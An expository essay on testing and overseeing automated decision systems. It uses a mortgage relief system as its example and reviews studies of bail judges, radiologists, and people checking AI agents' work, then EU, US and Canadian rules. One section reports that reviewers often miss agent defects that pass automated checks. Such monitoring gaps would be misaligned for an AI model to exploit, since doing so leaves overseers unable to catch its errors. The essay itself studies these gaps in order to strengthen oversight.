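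A silent trial can still prevent mistakes at launch. Researchers who tested chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service used a silent run to choose its settings and prepare the safety documents (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, 2026). Melissa McCradden, who leads a project on guidance for such trials, wants them to be mandatory for AI tools in medicine, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

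The mortgage lender could run its system for three months without acting on its choices, and collect the cases in which the system and the staff chose different relief. Two specialists could then judge these cases without knowing which choice came from the system. They should also judge a random sample of the cases in which the system and the staff agreed, because a system that learned from the staff's past decisions may have learned their mistakes, and those would never show up as disagreements.

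### Appeals, complaints and override logs

Once the system is in use, the people it affects and the staff who work with it also produce evidence. Suppose the lender refuses relief to 1,000 borrowers, 50 of them appeal and 20 win. At least 20 refusals, or 2%, were wrong. The lender can't apply the 40% success rate of appeals to all refusals, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. It also can't assume that the 950 refusals nobody appealed were right. Some of those borrowers may have been too ill to appeal, or may not have known that they could. Under Robodebt, many people with wrong debts never replied to the department's letters.

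The lender can estimate how many wrong refusals the appeals missed by reviewing a random 100 of the 950. If 10 of those are wrong, about 95 of the 950 probably are, nearly five times as many as the appeals revealed. The reviewers need access to facts outside the record and the authority to question the rule, or they will repeat the system's mistakes.

Appeals are more useful for finding out what went wrong than for measuring how often. For each successful appeal, the lender should note which fact changed the decision and whether the system already had it. If borrowers keep winning appeals because of insurance payments that the form doesn't cover, the lender needs to add a question about them. If the borrowers had already mentioned the payments in their letters, the system ignored or misused that information, and the lender can use paired cases to test how it handles such payments.

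Complaints can arrive sooner and cover problems that no appeal procedure recognises, such as a letter that nobody could understand. But they come from people who notice a problem and have the time and confidence to report it. A borrower, for example, may at first be grateful for a deferral that will only add to her debt. Complaints may also rise after a news report rather than a change in the system, so a rise is a reason to review a sample of cases but doesn't measure the error rate.

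Override logs record when staff replaced the system's decision with their own. A lack of overrides is weak evidence that the decisions were right. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) notes that users who mostly agree with a model may be relying on it appropriately or too much. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics that used a language model for advice. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. Treating every accepted recommendation as correct would have counted more than half of the harmful ones as successes.

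Overrides can also make a system look worse than it is. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that staff accept fewer alerts as the number of alerts grows, so they may dismiss an alert because they are tired, even when the system is right. Experiments are needed to test whether overrides improve decisions. The lender can make the log more informative by asking staff to give the fact behind each override and then recording how the case turned out. It can also have specialists review a random sample of accepted and overridden decisions without showing them what the system or the staff decided.

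## Experiments on human reviewers

When a system misses context, organisations usually have a person check its decisions and supply what the record leaves out. Some laws require such a reviewer. Experiments can test whether the reviewer improves the decisions.

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, described the best case for a human reviewer in 1954. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears this should drop the formula's prediction, because the injury will almost certainly keep him from going. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare.

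Few of the facts that reviewers find are decisive enough to justify overriding the system. Suppose a lender's system chooses between two kinds of relief and gets 90 of 100 cases right. A reviewer changes 20 of its decisions, of which only 5 were wrong. She has corrected 5 mistakes and made 15 new ones, so accuracy falls to 80%. An override helps only when the system is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. With a 10% error rate, the sign that prompts the override must therefore be more than nine times as common among the system's mistakes as among its correct decisions. A phone call in which the borrower says her employer has closed might meet that standard, but an odd tone in her letter probably wouldn't.

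Psychologists who followed Meehl concluded that people see too many exceptions that seem to justify overruling a formula. Part of their evidence is that formulas usually predict at least as well as people do. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. But these studies compared people's own predictions with a formula's, so they don't test what happens when a person sees the formula's answer and can overrule it.

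### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. In each of 37,855 cases, software had scored the defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and had recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of the recommendations to detain.

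The records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the misconduct rates of stricter and more lenient judges to estimate what the rate would have been if the court had released everyone below that score. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores, so no judge did badly just for being lenient.

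The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

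These judges had little chance to learn about a defendant's circumstances, because they generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A loan officer who phones the borrower might do better. The finding that some judges add value is also hard to use, because with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably tell which ones. A lender that wanted to keep only its best reviewers would have the same difficulty.

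### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In the bail study, the judges' extra information and their skill in using it are hard to separate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied the information directly. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI model's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray. The researchers compared the assessments with the combined opinion of five chest specialists who had seen the X-ray and the history, which they treated as the right answer.

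The history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the standard. Their estimates were off by about 22 percentage points on average, so this was a gain of roughly one point. The radiologists had useful context that the AI lacked, but it helped only a little in this task.

Seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them and they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Seeing the AI's estimate improved accuracy when the radiologist was unsure or the AI was confident, and reduced it when the radiologist was confident or the AI was unsure.

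People often explain such results by automation bias, the tendency to give a system's output too much weight relative to one's own evidence. A reviewer with this bias may accept a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because no alert appeared. This bias may explain why so many of the harmful recommendations in the Kenyan clinics reached clinicians' notes. But on average, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

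They also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose disease and no disease are equally likely at first, and a shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to put the chance of disease at 70%. The AI's estimate is also 70%, based on the same shadow. If she counts this as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds (7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9) and arrives at 84%. If the AI's estimate reflects nothing she hadn't already seen, the right figure is still 70%. A loan officer who reads the same record that the lender's system uses can make the same mistake whenever the system's assessment matches the officer's own.

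Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. Another option, collecting the two judgements separately and combining them with a formula, would have scored 0.88 on the measure used for the sepsis models, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a larger study of this idea, with over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models did better than either alone, because the two make different mistakes. Most organisations instead ask someone to check an answer that is already on the screen.

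### When people make a good system worse

The radiology result fits a wider pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

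How well people and AI perform together depends a lot on which is better at the task alone. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI beat people, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). In one of the pooled studies, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

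AI has improved a lot since June 2023, so reviewers are now more likely to perform worse than the system, at least when they have no more information than it does. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference. However, results varied widely between experiments, and comparison with the better of the reviewer and the system is a demanding test. An organisation doesn't know which is better until it has tested both.

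The Swedish screening trial showed that AI helped people read scans, but it is not a counterexample because it had no group in which the AI read scans alone. It therefore could not show whether people improved on the AI's results.

### Checking the work of agents

Most of those experiments used a single prediction that a person could accept or reject. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's work, which consists of many steps. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with a coding agent, whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily caught the defects that failed a check. They often missed the ones that passed, and were highly confident when they missed them. Many ran generic checks that could not have revealed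 the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. Loan staff would do something similar if they confirmed that every field on a form was complete without asking whether the borrower's income was likely to return.

A better display may not be enough to make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People given a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors that mattered. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. An organisation that relied on its reviewers' opinions of the new display could therefore overestimate how much it helped.

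*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors from the output alone and need to supervise agents while they run. That seems right for cases like the equipment that a hidden workflow took away again. But supervision is hard to keep up. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described watching YouTube while the agent worked, and another had stopped checking once it seemed to be doing a good job.

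*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) is more favourable to human oversight. It tested AI-assisted social-science research in which a person could refuse to approve a project, and found that this made the results more reliable. Three experts scored all 280 runs without knowing which version had produced them. The study counted a project as a success if the person stopped it because of a flaw, since the bad result was never released. That makes sense for research papers, which can wait, but when a lender stops a doubtful decision, the borrower still needs an answer before the next payment is due.

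Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes is true of the field in general. Real reviewers may know their cases better than volunteers do. They also do the work every day, outside experimental conditions.

### How many errors a reviewer can catch

Even a good reviewer sees only some of the decisions. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. Staff review a random 5%, or 500 decisions, which on average include 5 of the errors. If they catch 60% of the errors they see, they find 3, and the other 97 go through. The share of all errors found is the share of decisions reviewed times the share of errors caught in those decisions (5% × 60% = 3%), whatever the system's error rate. At five minutes a decision, the review takes about 42 hours of work a day.

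The reviewers will also change some correct decisions. If they change only 2% of the 495 correct decisions they see, they introduce about 10 errors, and the lender ends up with more errors than before.

| Cases reviewed each day | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 500 at random | 5 | 3 | 10 | 107 |
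| All 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |
| 500 that contain 40 of the errors | 40 | 24 | 9 | 85 |

With a 1% error rate and a 60% catch rate, review reduces errors only if reviewers wrongly change fewer than about 0.6% of the correct decisions they see. The bail judges fell well short of that standard. The last row shows that the same 500 reviews work better when people are sent the cases most likely to be wrong. A random sample is still useful for estimating the error rate, but the lender shouldn't rely on it to protect borrowers.

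How much human review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. One likely reason is that the second system gave better signals about which cases to check. The difference matters because many organisations rely on reviewers. The same paper cites a survey of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

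### Green's critique of oversight rules

If reviewers catch so little, requiring them may do harm. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies. He claims that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, and calling for "meaningful" oversight doesn't change that. He also claims that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, and when the tool fails, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

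Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a say in the decision.

The evidence is about averages. Some judges beat the algorithm, and people improve on AI in tasks they do better than the AI. This is a good reason not to give up on reviewers, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence, because an agency has to find out whether its own reviewers help.

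Green objects to using a reviewer to excuse a system that would otherwise be unacceptable. Another reply, that removing people can be worse, doesn't answer that objection. Robodebt did make things worse by removing most of the staff checks on mismatched incomes, but those staff gathered new facts rather than approving the software's debts one by one.

The more serious problem is that institutions can fail too. The Robodebt proposal went to Cabinet without mentioning averaging, so a formal review could have approved it. Green's second claim is also harder to establish than his first, because a survey of policies can't show how many agencies would have dropped a bad system if there had been no oversight rule. Either way, having a reviewer is not evidence that an organisation has its system's errors under control.

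### What makes review work

The best-supported condition is that the reviewer has relevant information the system lacks. The patient's history helped the radiologists, and the better judges seem to have gained their advantage from information of this kind. Extra information isn't enough by itself, because the worse judges had it too and it made their decisions less consistent. A lender could list the kinds of fact that justify an override, such as an insurance payment or a confirmed return to work, and require reviewers to name one whenever they override the system.

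A reviewer needs time to find such facts, but the experiments give only indirect evidence of how much. People told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were in a hurry. In the experiment itself, success depended on whether participants ran a check that could expose the fault. A two-minute phone call to the employer may be more useful than ten minutes rereading the record.

Reviewers have to be able to overrule a system in practice as well as on paper. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even when the predicted risk did not. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability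 for a mistake. Loan staff will likewise hesitate to overrule a system if they are blamed for overrides that go wrong but not for agreeing with bad decisions.

Putting reviewers under more pressure doesn't seem to help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before an election. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their previous behaviour.

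The case for feedback is plausible, but these studies barely test it. Bail judges never learn how the people they detained would have behaved. The radiologists studied 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand and still misjudged how much weight to give it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that many more patients would be best served by a radiologist with AI help if radiologists combined the information correctly. Training that achieved this would therefore be valuable, but nobody in the experiment tried to provide it.

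A manager can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting cases with known errors among the real ones. If the lender plants 50 wrong decisions and staff find 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a plausible range of about 46 to 72%. The lender should also plant borderline decisions that are right, to see how many its staff wrongly change. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) creates faults for software agents by leaving out requirements or changing meanings, and people then confirm that each fault is real. Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert. One interviewee said that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it", but Dissanayake and colleagues could not tell how long such an effect lasts.

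### Should people pass the same test?

The worse bail judges would fail a paired-case test, because their decisions about one defendant changed in response to what another defendant had done. A faulty lending system might similarly change its decision when only the borrower's surname changes. A lender that employs reviewers for their understanding of context should test them on the same pairs of cases as the system.

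One objection is that such a test leaves out things people can do, such as ringing the borrower, asking what the rule is for, objecting to it and answering for the result. Reviewers still need testing, but this is a reason to do it under working conditions, with a phone and their usual time. Some of what they offer is also separate from accuracy, since a borrower may reasonably want a person to hear her case even if that person is no better than the software at choosing relief.

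People and systems also don't need the same pass mark, because a loan officer who misjudges a type of case affects only the applications she handles, while a system repeats the mistake for every borrower in the same position. A reviewer who fails more pairs than the system can still be useful if she is good at the pairs it fails. To test this, the lender should give the same cases to the system alone, staff alone, and staff who can see the system's decision. If staff who see the decision do no better than the system alone, the lender should change which cases reviewers receive or what they can find out about them.

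## What the law requires and what organisations report

A lender that gives its system and its reviewers the same paired cases does more than the law usually requires. The EU's AI Act and data protection law, American guidance on bank models and Canada's rules for federal departments do not require proof that a system understands context. They call instead for measures such as documentation, accuracy tests, records of outcomes, an explanation, or a competent person who can overrule the system.

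### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The first of these covers software that approves mortgages. It may not cover software that only chooses relief for existing borrowers, depending on how far the software assesses their ability to pay.

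The Act comes closest to mentioning context in its rules on data. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use. This duty concerns what goes into the system, so a developer could include data on thousands of borrowers from towns with one large employer and still produce a model that doesn't account for such an employer closing.

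Developers' data practices must also cover their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under this rule, the developers of the American software that used the cost of care as a measure of need would have had to state that assumption, and a doctor could then have questioned it.

According to the Commission's text of *Article 13*, suppliers must also provide instructions for use that include the system's tested accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A lender might therefore learn that its system is right in 95% of ordinary cases and does worse when an employer has closed. But it would learn about the weakness only if the supplier knew of it or could have foreseen it, and Article 13 doesn't require the supplier to run paired cases to find out.

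The Commission's text of *Article 14* requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. It sets no minimum share of errors that these people must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper, discusses how to check whether an organisation meets such rules.

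Article 14 assumes that a reviewer can interpret the output, which may be a modest requirement. If the system puts a borrower's risk of missing a payment at 40%, the reviewer has to understand that about 40 of every 100 such borrowers will miss one, which she can do without knowing how the model reached the figure. But to judge whether 40% is wrong for this borrower, she needs either a fact the system lacks or a faithful account of what it relied on. Article 14 refers her to the "interpretation tools and methods available", which often give unfaithful accounts.

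The organisation that uses the system has its own duties under the Commission's text of *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative". An income figure is relevant to a request for payment relief, so the lender could probably comply without asking why the income fell, even though the figure alone isn't enough to choose between a deferral and a loan modification.

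None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

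Systems already in use on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that introduces a system in 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The amendments also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers in Article 26 is unchanged.

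The Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation relies on the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that significantly harms their interests in health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the "main elements of the decision". An organisation could meet this requirement by telling a borrower that software scored her application, that an officer followed the score, and that the main reason for the decision was her fall in income.

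It is unclear when this right takes effect. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date as 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not name Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed to December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no system counts as high-risk for this purpose.

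### The GDPR and two court rulings

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A borrower can use these rights to supply the fact missing from the record. Article 22 doesn't specify how thoroughly the human reviewer must reconsider the case or what the reviewer must know about the system.

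The word "solely" in Article 22 might have given organisations an easy way to avoid it. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for banks. The banks decided on the loans, so the agency arguably made no decisions itself. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a lender probably can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

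The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the ruling left open how much a company must disclose about an automated decision. The CJEU addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

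The Austrian court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose much more. This included the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, he also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

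The CJEU recognised a "genuine right to an explanation", which requires the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The person must be able to understand the explanation and tell from it which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company must meet it even if the system is complex.

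The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. Anyone with access to the system can check this with a paired-case test. The company in the Austrian case also has to explain why the result it gave the woman differed from the one that led to her being refused.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. The Austrian court had asked whether the woman must also receive enough information to verify this herself, but the CJEU's answer does not require this. The ruling barred the use of an Austrian provision that generally put business secrets first. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give that material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A public body may therefore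 have to check the explanation, and it would need the time and expertise to do so.

Even a faithful explanation covers only the data the system had. But it can show a borrower that the lender never considered why her income fell.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed altering it as part of a wider revision of digital rules. According to the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states settled their position on the wider revision on 21 October. The revision cannot become law without the European Parliament's approval.

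### American guidance on bank models

From 2011, American banks used SR 11-7, guidance on managing model risk that many people outside banking also treated as an example of good practice. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models was also withdrawn.

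The new guidance still asks for more of the evidence that bears on understanding than the European rules do. It describes three parts of validation:

- **Conceptual soundness:** the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. Where the theory behind a model is hard to assess, measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical.
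- **Outcomes analysis:** the bank compares the model's output with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

The first of these could expose a fault that outcomes analysis would miss, like the one in the pneumonia models. The guidance also warns that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

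Banks should also subject models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts with the knowledge to find problems, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. The lawyers who warned about Robodebt's averaging had the knowledge but not the influence. When a bank buys a model and the supplier keeps the code secret, the bank should still learn about the model's design and data and monitor its results.

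The guidance is advisory and mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though regulators can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe. It defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, and its examples are losses, reporting errors and bad decisions by the bank. A relief system that harmed borrowers might therefore pass if it was good for the bank's finances.

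A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls from their own risk practices. A language model that reads borrowers' letters therefore falls outside the guidance, although it is much harder to validate than the credit scoring models the guidance covers.

### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This questionnaire assigns the system to one of four levels, based on how seriously its decisions could affect people and how easily someone could reverse them.

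The department must test the system's data for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge a decision. Experts must review any system above the lowest level, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels. When a department licenses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it, for example in an audit or a court case.

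Of these four regimes, Canada's requires the widest mix of evidence from the organisation that makes the decisions. Its requirements depend on the stakes, so a department can't avoid the human decision by showing that its system is accurate. Its weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire itself. Officials as sure of their method as Robodebt's were might have underrated the harm, although publication and expert review would have given outsiders a chance to object. The directive also relies on the person who makes the final decision to improve it, and experiments on reviewers give little reason to assume that they will.

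### Which software the rules reach

Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, and a rule written for sophisticated models can fail to cover such a system. The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, so it probably excludes fixed formulas. The American guidance expressly excludes simple arithmetic and most fixed rules. The GDPR and the Canadian directive apply regardless of the technology used.

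| Rules | Main evidence they accept | Could cover a fixed averaging rule? | Could cover a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, accuracy tests, monitoring, logs, competent overseers, an explanation | Probably not | Yes |
| GDPR | An explanation, and a person who can reconsider the decision | Yes | Yes |
| American model-risk guidance | Analysis of the design, comparison with outcomes, monitoring, expert challenge | No | No |
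| Canadian directive | Impact assessment, tests, monitoring, expert review, an explanation, a human decision when stakes are high | Yes | Yes |

A duty that covers decisions can apply more widely than one that covers software. The FCA requires lenders to consider a mortgage customer's individual circumstances, whether a person, a formula or a language model chooses the relief. This rule makes context the legal standard but leaves lenders to work out how to prove that they met it across thousands of automated decisions.

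### What organisations report

In 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed nearly 120 financial firms in Britain, three-quarters of which already used AI. 46% of firms reported a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34% reported a "complete understanding". The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all AI uses and which firms understood less well than their own.

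About four in five firms using AI applied some method of explaining its output, and SHAP was among the most common. More than half of all uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Most of these firms therefore relied on people to oversee the technology, although many firms only partly understood it.

Hospitals have reported more directly on what they check. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their medical records software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy with data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Those that had not tested accuracy on their own data may have relied on the supplier's figures, which is risky when accuracy varies widely between hospitals,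 as it did for Epic's first sepsis model.

Evidence on human oversight is more anecdotal. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a practitioner describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof that competent people oversee their AI. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether they catch errors. The account is one person's impression and doesn't establish how common the practice is.

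The survey figures are also hard to interpret. "Partial understanding" has no agreed meaning, and the British survey did not test anyone's knowledge. A firm that has examined its system closely, and seen how much it can't explain, may report less understanding than a firm that has read only the supplier's brochure. Firms may also want to look competent to the regulator asking the question. The percentages count firms, so a bank with a hundred models gives one answer for all of them.

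The question was also about the firm's understanding of the technology, which is separate from whether the technology responds to a customer's circumstances. For example, a lender could fully understand a three-line rule that doesn't take into account why a borrower lost her income.

A regulator would learn more by asking lenders for test results. For example, it could ask how each lender's system performed when last tested on borrowers whose employer had closed, how many cases the test included, and who decided the right answers. These questions would also reveal which lenders had never run such a test.

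## How much evidence is enough and how to design oversight

### A claim that someone can approve or refuse

A lender can approve or refuse a claim about an automated system if the claim specifies the system, the decision, the range of cases and the failures the lender will tolerate. It can't approve the statement "the system understands hardship", because nobody could say which test result would prove it false. A lender might instead claim that version 3 of its relief system can grant payment deferrals of up to three months without a staff check, but only to borrowers whose income fell for a temporary reason with a known end date. The claim would also include a limit on errors, such as no more than 2% of these deferrals being wrong for the borrower.

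Under this wording, an approval of version 3 doesn't extend to the update that the supplier installs next month. The claim also doesn't cover refusals, changes to the length of a loan, or borrowers whose employers have closed. The phrase "wrong for the borrower" prevents the lender from counting only missed payments as errors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI that acts in the physical world, recommends that such a claim also cover the system's tools and who has authority over it. The organisation should state in advance which changes or observations would require it to restrict or retest the system.

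### The assurance case

In safety-critical industries such as nuclear power, engineers put a claim of this kind at the top of an assurance case. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) cites a 1995 definition of an assurance case as written evidence that makes a sound and persuasive argument for relying on a system in a particular use and setting.

The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones and explains why together they are enough to support it. The lender might argue that its automatic deferrals will rarely be wrong if the record contains the facts that determine the right relief, the system uses those facts correctly, and every other kind of case goes to staff. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as paired-case tests to check that the system uses the facts correctly. The argument should also list its assumptions, as *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) does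 for a computer model of British airspace.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even if the evidence is accurate. Suppose the specialists who wrote the lender's paired cases have only dealt with salaried employees. The system's pass rate may be correct, but it is weak evidence of how the system handles self-employed borrowers. The lender can write more pairs, exclude the self-employed from the claim, or record the defeater as unresolved and let the approver decide whether it matters.

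A large body of evidence can be weaker than it looks. If the same two specialists wrote the paired cases and judged the system's decisions in a silent run, a mistaken view of hardship would affect both results. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

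The tolerated error rate should depend on how much harm an error does and whether anyone can undo it. Let *H* be the average harm per decision that the lender is willing to accept, *C* the harm from an error that nobody reverses, and *q* the share of errors that somebody reverses before they do damage. The tolerated error rate is then

*H* / (*C* × (1 − *q*)).

Suppose *H* is £1, a wrong deferral costs the borrower £50 on average, and nobody reverses wrong deferrals. The tolerated error rate is then 2%, and by the rule of three, about 150 cases without an error would support it. Wrong refusals are much worse because some borrowers lose their homes. If the average harm is £5,000, the tolerated rate is one in 5,000, and supporting it would take about 15,000 cases without an error. A lender that refuses 1,000 requests a year would need 15 years to collect that many.

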